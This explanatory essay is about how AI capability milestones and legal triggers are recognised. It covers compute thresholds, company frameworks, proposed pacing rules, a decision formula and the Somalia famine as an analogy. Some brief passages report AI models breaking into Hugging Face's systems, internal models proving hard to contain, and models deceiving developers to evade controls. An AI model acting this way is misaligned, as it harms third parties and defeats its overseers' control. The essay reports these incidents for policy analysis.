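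The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants time to fix problems before publication. Such delays are normal for security flaws, where early disclosure helps attackers, but they also mean that the company may know about a danger for some time before the public does. Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell whether a report of no problems came from a thorough search or from restricted access.

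Researchers told NPR that the program fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but said the arrangement didn't meet Sam Altman's 12 September pledge of employee-level access.

What assessors are asked to judge matters at least as much as what they can access. Apollo and Transluce are examining how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice misbehavior. Neither pilot includes an independent ruling on whether a model has reached High in biology or Critical in cybersecurity. The pilots could improve the evidence for such a ruling, but OpenAI's leaders would still make it. OpenAI's internal capacity to assess these risks is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times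 report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denies this.

### Company ratings as forecasting outcomes

Forecasters like these ratings because they come from a named source on a definite date. In December 2024 the forecasting group Sage ran a survey about AI in 2025 with four questions on the risk categories then tracked in OpenAI's framework: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

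Four months later OpenAI rewrote the list. It removed persuasion, split autonomy into several parts, moved nuclear and radiological risks to a research category and dropped the ratings "low" and "medium". Forecasts about whether a model would reach "medium" for persuasion now referred to a category and a rating that no longer existed. Sage did resolve its questions, but a company can change its scale after a survey has adopted it.

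A precautionary rating, like a company's announcement of AGI, can resolve a question about what the company did, but not one about what its model could do. The answer can also depend on the question's exact wording. Suppose a question had asked whether OpenAI would rate any model Critical by 31 August 2026. By then, OpenAI had announced that it couldn't rule out that level for Astra and had begun to act accordingly. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, one day after the deadline. An adjudicator who counted the precautionary finding would have resolved the question as yes, while one who required a definite rating would have resolved it as no.

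## What do AI laws use as triggers?

A company judges its own models under its safety framework. Legislators wanted a trigger that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of a model, so the three main AI laws start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

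| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law measures | Training compute above 10²⁵, or wider evidence if the European Commission designates the model | Training compute above 10²⁶; the heaviest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | The same two numbers, after amendments in 2026 |
| When the duty begins | Within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of the developer learning that it will | When a developer starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold | From 1 January 2027 |
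| Who can change the threshold | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object | The legislature, with yearly advice from the state's Department of Technology | The legislature |
| Who can contest the result | The developer, before the Commission and then in the EU courts | Nobody in advance; a court decides if the attorney general sues | As in California |

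### Presumption, designation and alerts

The EU's formal trigger is capability. The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model only creates a presumption that it has them. The developer must then notify the Commission, and can argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.

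The two-week period starts on the day the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold, which can be during training or even before it. The recognition date can therefore come before the occurrence date.

The Commission can designate a model even if it falls below the 10²⁵ threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. An annex lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months but has to give new reasons.

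This panel is the closest thing in AI law to the NBER committee. Its experts look at several kinds of evidence without being bound by a formula. But the panel can only issue an alert, and the Commission, a political body, decides what to do. The panel also depends on the Commission to demand documents from a company, so it would find it hard to write an alert about a model that outsiders have never used.

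California has no equivalent procedure. A developer decides for itself whether it has trained a "frontier model", and the state does not confirm the answer. If it has, and it earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. New York's law has much the same structure, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the filings.

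### Why legislators chose compute

In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), on 15.6 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta's engineers could have calculated before training began that the model would pass the EU's threshold but fall short of the American one.

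According to the AI Act's preamble, one reason developers must notify early is that they allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will qualify. Similarly, when the Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

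A compute threshold can apply before a model exists, when there is nothing yet to test for capability. Compute also leaves less room for argument, as the unemployment rate does in the Sahm rule, and the threshold spares universities and small firms that cannot afford such a large training run. When legislators were drafting the laws, compute was a fair guide to ability because larger training runs had reliably produced better models.

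### Does compute still track capability?

Training compute was already an unreliable guide to capability before SB 53 passed. Five months after Llama 3.1 came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which outscored it on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than a tenth of Llama's total and about a third of the EU's threshold.

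Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models had nonetheless advanced the frontier. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute. Because companies usually keep these figures secret, only the developer can easily verify a number that was supposed to be easy to check.

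Coverage depends on which computing power each law counts. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The AI Act's preamble also counts the computing power used to generate synthetic training data. For example, a model might use 6 × 10²⁵ operations for its first stage of training, 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁵ for synthetic data. The total would be 11 × 10²⁵ under the EU's method and 9 × 10²⁵ under California's, just below California's threshold.

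backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages, so leaving them out can't explain its low totals. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones could have used more. California's SB 53 applies to Anthropic only if at least one Claude model passed 10²⁶ operations. In that case, Anthropic is a frontier developer and must have a published framework, but it needs a release report only for the models above the threshold. A model with "considerably less" than 10²⁶ operations could still be several times over Europe's threshold.

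More capable models can also now stay below the American threshold, although no one has amended it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations when California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁵ fourteen months later. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. That would roughly restore the coverage of 2025, but the threshold would need to be lowered again in a little over a year.

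Whether the training-compute threshold should keep falling depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch models that pose a fixed danger, such as helping a novice with a biological weapon, has to fall as training becomes more efficient. But the EU's definition refers to the most advanced models. A threshold meant to catch only those models should track the compute used to train them, which might mean raising it, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

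Compute triggers have already missed at least one incident. McCandlish said that because regulation relies on compute, it did not cover the case in which OpenAI models exploited Hugging Face's systems. BackslashN worried about a larger miss, because some proposals for international agreements assume that inspectors can find dangerous projects by monitoring the biggest computing clusters, and a frontier model may no longer need such a cluster.

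### What else could a law measure?

Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about. A statute could require trials that compare people with and without the model's help, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes this method. The statute would have to specify how large an improvement counts, who recruits the novice participants, and what happens until the results are in.

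Overall ability is even harder to measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of a thermometer, on which every degree is an equal step. A gain of five points on a benchmark may be trivial or enormous, depending on the questions. A legal threshold doesn't strictly need equal steps, since a court only has to know which side of it a model is on, but a rule about a "large" improvement does.

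Legislators could instead base a trigger on how much AI speeds up AI research, which may be the ability that matters most. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that companies could publish: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult such a trigger would be to enforce. The evaluators had unusually good access, and Anthropic let them publish their main conclusions, but it redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A regulator who imposed a duty based on such evidence could hardly explain the decision to a rival company or in open court.

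Revenue is simple to audit and excludes small firms, but it doesn't measure anything about the model itself. A well-funded laboratory with no products, as Safe Superintelligence planned to be when Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in 2024, could train a dangerous model while earning nothing. Because SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a fast-growing company could also count as below the threshold for up to twelve months after its sales passed it. Revenue makes sense as a second condition that limits the paperwork to companies able to handle it, which is how California uses it.

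Incident reports rely least on theory. In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. New York allows 72 hours. False alarms are rare because something has already gone wrong, but that also means the report comes too late to warn the people harmed. The reporting period also starts only when someone notices the incident.

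California's incident rule has the same weakness as its compute rule, because it covers only frontier models. Its definition of an incident is also narrow. It includes injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injured nobody might not qualify even if the compute threshold were 10²⁵.

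The remaining alternative is designation by an official body, which can respond to any evidence. It is the only one of these alternatives that could have covered a model like DeepSeek's V3 without a change to the law. It is also the slowest and the easiest to challenge, and the body has to know that the model exists. Of the three laws, the EU's seems the most sensible because it combines a crude numerical threshold, which works early, with designation for the models the threshold misses.

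### A wait before a model improves its successor

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In November, he outlined a proposed law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles, summarized in Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use. The government or licensed firms would test the models, and could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A model that reached a capability threshold could not go ahead without matching gains in safety.

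Amodei's new proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a "significantly more capable" model can help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

One advantage of a wait over most triggers is that it runs by the calendar, so nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous before the pause begins. But officials would still have to determine whether the model is much more capable than the last, when its training ended, and whether particular work counts as improving a successor. The first is difficult because of Lewis's missing thermometer. The second is difficult because developers save and use unfinished versions of a model during training. It matters for Anthropic's own commitment,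 which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, because that commitment covers the 14 days "after training". The third is difficult because a better method for training safe models is often better for training models in general.

The wait may also be too short for the tests it is supposed to allow. In the invented example where a company's model finished training on 10 March 2027, a 90-day wait would have ended on 8 June, but the company didn't get its trial results until 2 August.

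*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two. The effect is small because research continues with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. That reasoning doesn't depend on the model, which is speculative, but the figures do.

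Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI development to stop, was nearly speechless at the 14-day delay. Amodei answers that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay.

### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's plan made the news, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and they want companies to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI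 can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Taken literally, the limit requires a measure of AI, a measure of people and a way to compare them. OpenAI suggests measuring AI by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 4, the model is as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Researchers calculate perplexity from the loss, the prediction error that the first stage of training reduces. But perplexity can't provide the comparison with people. Shlegeris and colleagues had already found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that models beat people at this task, and nobody would call the models of 2022 superintelligent.

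It isn't a dependable measure of AI either. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish its losses and published Anthropic's, but warned that the figure leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of his numbers, with Anthropic's index of general capability beside them:

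| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A law prohibiting any model with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Kaplan adds that developers can shift the loss by changing their training or the format of the test, and that a cap would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability, and credited reasoning models, which get much of their skill from reinforcement learning.

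OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based on loss together with other measurements, so these objections don't rule out the plan. They do mean that the limits would have to depend mostly on the other measurements. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is probably a better trigger than intelligence, and researchers can test it without deciding how smart a person is.

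### Deadlines under the White House accord

Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, agreeing to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Reuters reported that the companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027.

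These triggers are dates, so nobody needs to decide whether a model has reached a milestone. An official can check on New Year's Day whether a company has an auditor. Checking whether the audit is any good requires the standards, which arrive a month later. It also requires judging whether the controls would work on models that may be much stronger by then. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "police yourselves". The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

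### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve itself. The suspicion has some basis, because a leading company can afford licensed testers and resident evaluators when a challenger may not, and a rule that slows every company preserves their current ranking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a related worry, although he wants regulation. He agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the company winning the race should design the regulation.

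Anthropic's defenders can point out that the plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and says that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses these passages. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. McCandlish argues that a threshold of 10²⁵ would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. That is plausible, but it depends on comparing Anthropic with rivals whose figures it admits it can't see.

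Karpf's objection is weakest against a compute threshold, which a legislature can set and a company can't reinterpret. It is stronger against the newer proposals, where somebody has to define "significantly more capable" or "adequate safeguards", and the companies have nearly all the evidence. The objection would be much weaker if a public body wrote those definitions and could demand the data to apply them.

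## What does late recognition cost, and what does a false alarm cost?

Part of the disagreement over Amodei's plan is about whether it is worse to slow down for a danger that isn't there or to recognize a real one late. Arithmetic can show which facts matter most, but it can't settle the question.

### How far an ability grows during the lag

Suppose an ability doubles every d months, and the responsible body recognizes a milestone L months after a model reaches it. By then the best models have improved by this factor:

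growth during the lag = 2^(L/d)

By the time a milestone is recognized, the ability has doubled if the lag was one doubling time and grown eightfold if it was three.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) estimates a doubling time for the ability to choose good experiments in AI research, which affects how fast AI will advance. In each of its eight tasks, a model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model reads the results and decides what to try next. The baseline for each task is the best attempt by any of the 24 human experts recruited for the study. A model that matches the baseline score with half the computing time has an efficiency of 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, and the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

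Suppose a committee took as long to recognize AI milestones as the NBER takes to announce recessions, an average of 7.3 months. If efficiency doubles every three months, then by the time the committee announced that a model had matched the experts, the newest models would be 2^(7.3/3), or about 5.4, times as efficient as that model. They would need about 7.4 hours of computing for a result that took the expert 40 hours. With half the lag, they would be about 2.3 times as efficient.

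The result depends heavily on the doubling time, for which the 95 percent range runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months.

| What doubles | Doubling time (months) | Growth over 7.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency since December 2025 | 3.0 | 5.4 times |
| The same, at the fast end of the range | 1.7 | About 20 times |
| The same, at the slow end | 5.0 | 2.8 times |
| Efficiency before December 2025 | 14.0 | 1.4 times |
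| Quality of the final result, 2023–2026 | 14.6 | 1.4 times |

The last row comes from the same experiments but measures only the quality of a model's final result, regardless of how much computing the model used. Anyone who quotes the 5.4 therefore has to explain what has grown. Efficiency indicates how much research a company can get out of its chips, but it is a weaker guide to discoveries. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature.

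The recent trend also covers less than a year, and the tasks come with a quick, reliable score that real research seldom offers. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, though with so few tasks this could be chance. Efficiency fell by a similar proportion for both models, so the estimated doubling time may be more reliable than the estimated level of efficiency.

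The formula describes the best models available at any given time. The invented company's model was no more capable on 2 August than on 10 March, but the company and its competitors could have trained better ones in those 145 days. With a three-month doubling time, the best of them would have been about three times as efficient.

Harm may not grow in proportion to ability. Once a model can help a novice build a biological weapon, the danger may depend mainly on how many people can use it and for how long, so the harm from late recognition would be roughly proportional to the delay in recognizing that ability. Late recognition could be worse for AI research, because each model can help build the next. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive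 extrapolation, and it assumes that results from experiments on a single chip carry over to research on enormous clusters.

### When to act under doubt

If waiting is expensive, a safety board should act before it is certain. How long before depends on what a false alarm would cost. Let p be the probability that a model has reached the dangerous level, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. A board that acts pays F if it is wrong, an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. A board that waits pays M if the model has reached the level, an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when

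p > F / (F + M)

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the board should act when the probability that the milestone has been reached is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost $10 million and a miss $200 million. At a probability of 10 percent, acting has an expected cost of $9 million and waiting $20 million, so the board should act. At 3 percent, the expected costs are $9.7 million and $6 million, so it should wait. Companies that add safeguards because they can't rule out that a level has been reached are also choosing a low threshold, whether or not they have written down the two costs.

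The formula assumes the safeguards would prevent all the harm. If they would prevent only half, acting on a true alarm saves 10F instead of 20F, and the threshold for acting rises to 9 percent.

It matters more whether the board can reverse its decision. Suppose a test due in a month will settle the question, and a tenth of the harm from a miss would occur during that month. Waiting for the test then risks 2F. If the board can pause the model and resume a month later, a false alarm does only the harm of a month's pause, perhaps a tenth of F, and the bar stays at 5 percent. If the action is permanent, such as deleting the model, a false alarm does the full harm of F, and the bar rises to F/(F + 2F), or 33 percent. But some misses are permanent too, which lowers the bar; for example, a company can't recall a model's weights after publishing them.

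A board that acted whenever its estimate reached 1/21, and whose estimates were accurate, would be wrong 20 times for every time it was right. Even though it was following the rule correctly, hardly anyone would be listening by the tenth false alarm. Suppose each false alarm makes people 10 percentage points less likely to heed a later warning about an equally large danger. That adds 2F to the cost of a false alarm, for a total of 3F, and raises the threshold for acting to 3/23, or 13 percent. The Sahm rule's false alarm in 2024 did little damage of this kind, but no government had sent out money because of it.

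### The famine declaration in Somalia

In famine relief, a formal declaration brings in money, and researchers have tried to count the people who died before and after one. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a UN-backed system, ranks hunger in five phases, the last of which is famine. *Famine in Somalia* (2012), by the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), describes the thresholds for that phase and the evidence from 2011. More than 30 percent of children must be acutely malnourished, more than 2 people in every 10,000 must be dying each day, and at least 20 percent of households must face extreme food shortages. Survey teams worked in 16 places in southern Somalia that July. Malnutrition exceeded its threshold in 11 of them, and the death rate exceeded its threshold in five areas. On 20 July the UN declared famine in two regions.

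So the declaration came within weeks of the decisive data. Most of the delay came from the thresholds, which measure harm that has already happened. In a district of 500,000 people, the death threshold is 100 deaths a day, when 25 to 40 would be normal for southern and central Somalia. Surveyors asked households about the previous three months, so by the time they measured an average that high, about 9,000 people in the district would have died.

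Warnings had come much earlier. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) counts 11 months of them, including a specific famine warning in March. Bailey's *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (2012), a study for the think tank Chatham House, reports that the two organizations monitoring hunger in Somalia issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings in that time. Donors barely responded. They had given $309 million by 20 July, and a month later the total was $625 million. Large relief programs started even later, according to DFAT's *The Australian response*, an Australian government review.

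Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia, 2010-2012*, estimated that 258,000 more people died than would have without the crisis. The World Food Programme's director for Somalia later said that half of the deaths came before famine was declared, according to Global Issues' *Catastrophic hunger levels leave 500,000 children at risk of dying in Somalia* (2022). The International Rescue Committee has said the same. The Week's *How famine killed 133,000 kids in Somalia* puts the deaths before the declaration at 120,000, or 47 percent of Checchi and Robinson's total.

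The estimate that half the deaths came before the declaration is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests, because it depends on the months with the weakest evidence. Few surveys covered the months before May 2011, so for most of that period Checchi and Robinson had to infer deaths from food prices, conflict, epidemics and the presence of aid. Their total also ranged from 143,000 to 273,000, depending on how they estimated normal mortality. But if only a third of the deaths came before the declaration, that would still be 86,000 people.

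An earlier declaration would not have saved all of them. Al Shabaab, the Islamist group that controlled the famine areas, had banned most of the large aid agencies. US anti-terrorism law exposed aid workers to up to 15 years in prison if supplies reached the group. Bailey reports that funding for the region had also fallen by half between 2008 and 2011. The declaration seems to have changed the politics more than it changed what people knew about the crisis, and the United States partly relaxed its restrictions afterward.

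Bailey interviewed 30 people who fund relief, deliver it or issue the warnings, and found that officials had good personal reasons to wait. Superiors could trace the waste to them if they paid for a famine that never came, but they shared the blame with every other donor if they paid too late. "We are asking these guys to put their jobs on the line," one aid worker said. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, a later review, adds that donors struggled with forecasts expressed as probabilities. In the formula, the officials were using their own F and M, which gave them a far higher threshold for acting than if they had counted the harm to hungry people.

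Bailey's figures for two other places show roughly what the threshold for acting should have been. In Wajir, a district of Kenya, early action against a drought would cost $85 million and an emergency response $257 million. A false alarm therefore wastes $85 million and a miss adds $172 million, so donors should act once the probability of drought reaches 33 percent. In southern Ethiopia, where the costs are $209 million and $1,614 million, the threshold is 13 percent. Both thresholds would be lower if the calculations put any value on the lives saved, since they count only money.

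A successful early response can look like a false alarm. In September 2022, the heads of UN and other aid agencies warned that famine was unfolding in two Somali districts and would probably last until March unless aid increased sharply (Inter-Agency Standing Committee, 2022). By December, the UN's humanitarian office was saying that local communities and relief teams had prevented famine (Global Issues, *Somalia*, 2022). A skeptic could reply that the predicted famine never came. Settling the argument would require knowing what would have happened in Somalia without the aid. Similarly, if an AI company installs filters and then sees no attack, it would have to know what would have happened without them to tell whether they prevented one.

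The comparison with AI is strongest on incentives. People who could have acted on a warning waited for an official label, and CARE International UK complains in *The mathematics of crisis* that the lack of a declaration becomes an excuse for inaction. Safety boards and regulators could easily wait in the same way while a model is just below a dangerous capability level. The Somali case is also a warning about levels defined by effects, such as OpenAI's lagging indicator for self-improvement, because a body can declare such a level promptly and still be too late.

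The Somali crisis is a poor guide to how much harm a late AI declaration would do. Relief workers know that food and medicine save starving people, whereas AI safeguards have a much shorter track record. Most thresholds for dangerous capabilities also describe what a model could do, so a company can recognize that a model has reached one before anybody gets hurt. Finally, hunger can ease on its own, as when good harvests in early 2012 helped end the crisis, but AI models don't become less capable on their own.

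Aid agencies have also had chances to improve. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* describes a more proactive response to the drought of 2017–2019. The IPC now reports the risk of famine separately from famine. In November 2026 it announced that the risk had fallen in Baidoa, one of the two districts in the 2022 warning (allAfrica, *Somalia*, 2026).

### Models that outsiders can't see

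The warnings in Somalia were public, but the best evidence about AI may never leave the company. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes unreleased models at both companies that are far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years. Outsiders learned of this ability when Anthropic presented the proof, and only the company knows how long the model had possessed it.

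Outsiders often recognize a milestone later than the developer does because they have to wait for the company to disclose it. Suppose a model reaches a dangerous level of some ability on 1 January. The company's staff conclude this on 1 March, the company tells the public on 1 September, and outside experts accept it on 1 October. The company's lag is two months and everyone else's is nine. If the ability doubles every three months, the best models have improved by a factor of 1.6 when the company recognizes the milestone and by a factor of 8 when outsiders do. A legislature that began work in October would be reacting to a model far less capable than the developer's latest.

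Published trends have the same delay. Jaffe and Sherburn date each model by its general release, so their chart shows when the public could first use an ability, which may be months after it existed. Mills reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did, a chart of public models would flatten while progress continued internally, and forecasters could easily mistake that for a slowdown in AI progress.

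Withholding a model is a precaution, but it also delays recognition by everyone outside the company. It protects the public from people who would misuse the model, but not from accidents inside the company. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Companies have honest reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of a new hacking ability could help attackers, and news of a breakthrough could push rivals to go faster. These are better reasons to withhold the method than to hide that a model has crossed a threshold. Companies also have more to gain from announcing a proof than a failed safety test. The public heard about internal tests from anonymous employees, who told Mills that the tests had shown the strongest models to be difficult, if not impossible, to contain. Their accounts are good evidence of a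 gap between internal and public models, but they don't establish its size or when any model crossed a particular threshold.

### The case against early triggers

Critics of early triggers can start by objecting that nobody has measured M, so whoever chooses its value can determine the formula's result. Somebody who fears a catastrophe might set M at 10,000 times F. The threshold would then fall to 0.01 percent, and no test could show that a danger was less likely than that, so the formula would justify almost any restriction for as long as anyone was worried.

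The harm from a false alarm is also easy to underestimate. In famine relief, officials could see wasted money more clearly than lives lost to delay. With AI, the harm from a false alarm may be harder to see than the harm from delay. If a company shelves a model that might have helped to find a drug, nobody can name the patients who would have taken it.

Some alarms turn out to be unnecessary. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce disinformation. It released the model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm and OpenAI could end it with a single decision, but critics accused the company of hype, which probably made its later warnings less credible.

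A legislature can't easily reverse an early law. People know least about a technology when it is new, so legislators are likely to choose the wrong measure. By the time the mistake is obvious, companies and officials have organized their work around the law. The American compute thresholds are an example, since they already miss some of the most capable models.

Early triggers can also favor the companies that are already ahead, which was Sacks's charge against Amodei's plan. That advantage grows if a developer responds to an alarm by keeping its strongest models in house, because it can continue to use them itself. Mills describes a possible future in which companies let outsiders benefit through products but keep the frontier models to themselves. That might be safer than releasing the models, but it would leave a few companies with abilities nobody else had.

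One reply to much of this is the if-then commitment, which takes the form "if a model can do X, then we will have safeguards Y in place before we go further". Holden Karnofsky, whose definition of transformative AI many forecasters use, made the case for such commitments in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Advocates argue that people who expect the danger soon and people who doubt it will ever come can accept the same commitment, because they only have to agree on what to do if it comes. If no model ever gains the ability, the safeguards never take effect, and companies have paid only for planning and tests.

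This is a good answer to the worry about dangers that don't arrive. It also partly answers the worry about poor rules, since a company can revise its commitment faster than a legislature can amend a law, although companies have sometimes revised theirs for their own convenience. It helps new competitors less unless the rules exempt them, because they have to pay for the tests even if the danger never comes.

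The reply also assumes that people can tell when the "if" has come true. A company that acts because it can't rule out a capability level may add safeguards when the danger isn't there. Anthropic added filters and tighter security to Claude Opus 4 for this reason, but it could still sell the model, so a mistake would have done modest harm and a threshold of around 5 percent is easy to defend. The same evidence would be a much weaker basis for an indefinite ban on training, where a mistake would do far more harm and take longer to undo.

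## How can forecasts and triggers be written when the answer will come late?

A safety board that acts at a 5 percent chance that a model has reached the dangerous level needs an estimate of that chance. The price on a forecasting site is a forecast of how a question will resolve. When resolution is late or unreliable, that forecast can differ greatly from the probability the board needs.

### Working back from a price

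Let p be the chance that a milestone really occurs, m the chance that the adjudicator fails to credit a real one, and f the chance of a mistaken yes. Then

P(yes) = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose forecasters put p at 60 percent, m at 30 percent and f at 5 percent. The chance of a correct yes is 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42, and the chance of a mistaken one is 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.02. They should forecast 44 percent, even though they think the milestone is more likely than not. A reader who knew m and f could recover their real opinion:

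p = (P(yes) − f) / (1 − m − f)

Here p is (0.44 − 0.05) / 0.65, or 60 percent. A reader who has to guess m learns much less from the forecast. With the same f, a forecast of 44 percent implies a p of 46 percent if m is 10 percent, and 87 percent if m is 50 percent.

Resolution errors can also push a forecast up. With the original m and f, a question about a milestone with a 2 percent chance of occurring has a 6.3 percent chance of resolving yes, and most of that is the chance of a mistaken yes.

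People seldom know m and f. Bosse and colleagues could estimate an error rate for their automated system because an expert checked 100 of its answers. But an AGI question resolves only once, and people disagree about the correct answer. Forecasters may also assume different values for m and f, so the crowd's forecast mixes their opinions about the adjudicator with their opinions about AI.

### What a deadline leaves out

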